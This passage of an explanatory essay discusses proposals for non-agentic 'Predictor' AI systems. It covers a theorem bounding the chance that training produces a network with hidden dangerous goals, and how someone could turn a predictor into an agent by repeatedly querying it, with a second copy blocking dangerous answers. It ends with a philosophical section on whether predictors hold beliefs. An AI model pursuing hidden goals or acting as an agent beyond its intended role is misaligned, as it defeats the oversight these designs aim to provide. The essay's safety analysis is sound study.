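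Others worry that a network with hidden goals could arise by accident. The 2025 paper replies that a theory containing such goals would be longer and so less probable. Ten extra bits would divide its prior by 1,024. But this is a reason to expect few goals in the theories, and the goals might be in the network that approximates them. The 2026 paper addresses that possibility with a theorem:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

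We group untrained networks by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, but it is difficult to show that R and C are small because, according to the paper, nobody can directly calculate either in practice.

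To suggest how small R might be, the authors imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If each mistake had an independent probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The authors say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This figure is a poor guide to the real risk, because a single blind spot, such as a failure to notice gradual harm, could cause all the mistakes at once. If one network in a million had that blind spot, the probability of all 10,000 mistakes would be about one in a million.

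People could also turn the system into an agent on purpose. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that someone could keep asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers and report back the results. They proposed laws against misuse and a second copy of the system to block dangerous answers. The 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse.

### Weighing hypotheses where there is no agent

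The ease of this conversion is awkward for the view that only whole agents hold beliefs. Suppose the engineer has used the Predictor for months to answer questions about the lake. She then connects it to a program that controls the sluice and must not open it if the risk to the river fish is above 5 per cent. The Predictor estimates the risk at 69 per cent, so the sluice stays shut. The whole system now acts on the estimate, but nothing in the Predictor has changed.

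If the Predictor believed that the fish were in danger while it only answered questions, it is hard to see why connecting it to a sluice would end that belief. If the belief remained, a component of an agent would hold a belief of its own. Bennett and Hacker can avoid this conclusion by denying that the Predictor ever believed anything, while still accepting that it weighs hypotheses in the statistical sense. But they would then also have to deny that a Predictor had beliefs even if it explained the deaths of the fish better than any biologist could.

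We can explain the Predictor's answers about the river, including how they change after the test in the tank, by saying only that it gives this a probability of 0.69. If we said that it believed the fish were in danger, we might also expect it to raise the alarm without being asked, and it wouldn't. The program that controls the sluice responds to the danger, so there is more reason to say that the combined system believes the fish are in danger. On this view, a system can weigh hypotheses without being an agent, but we have less reason to call the result a belief until something acts on it.
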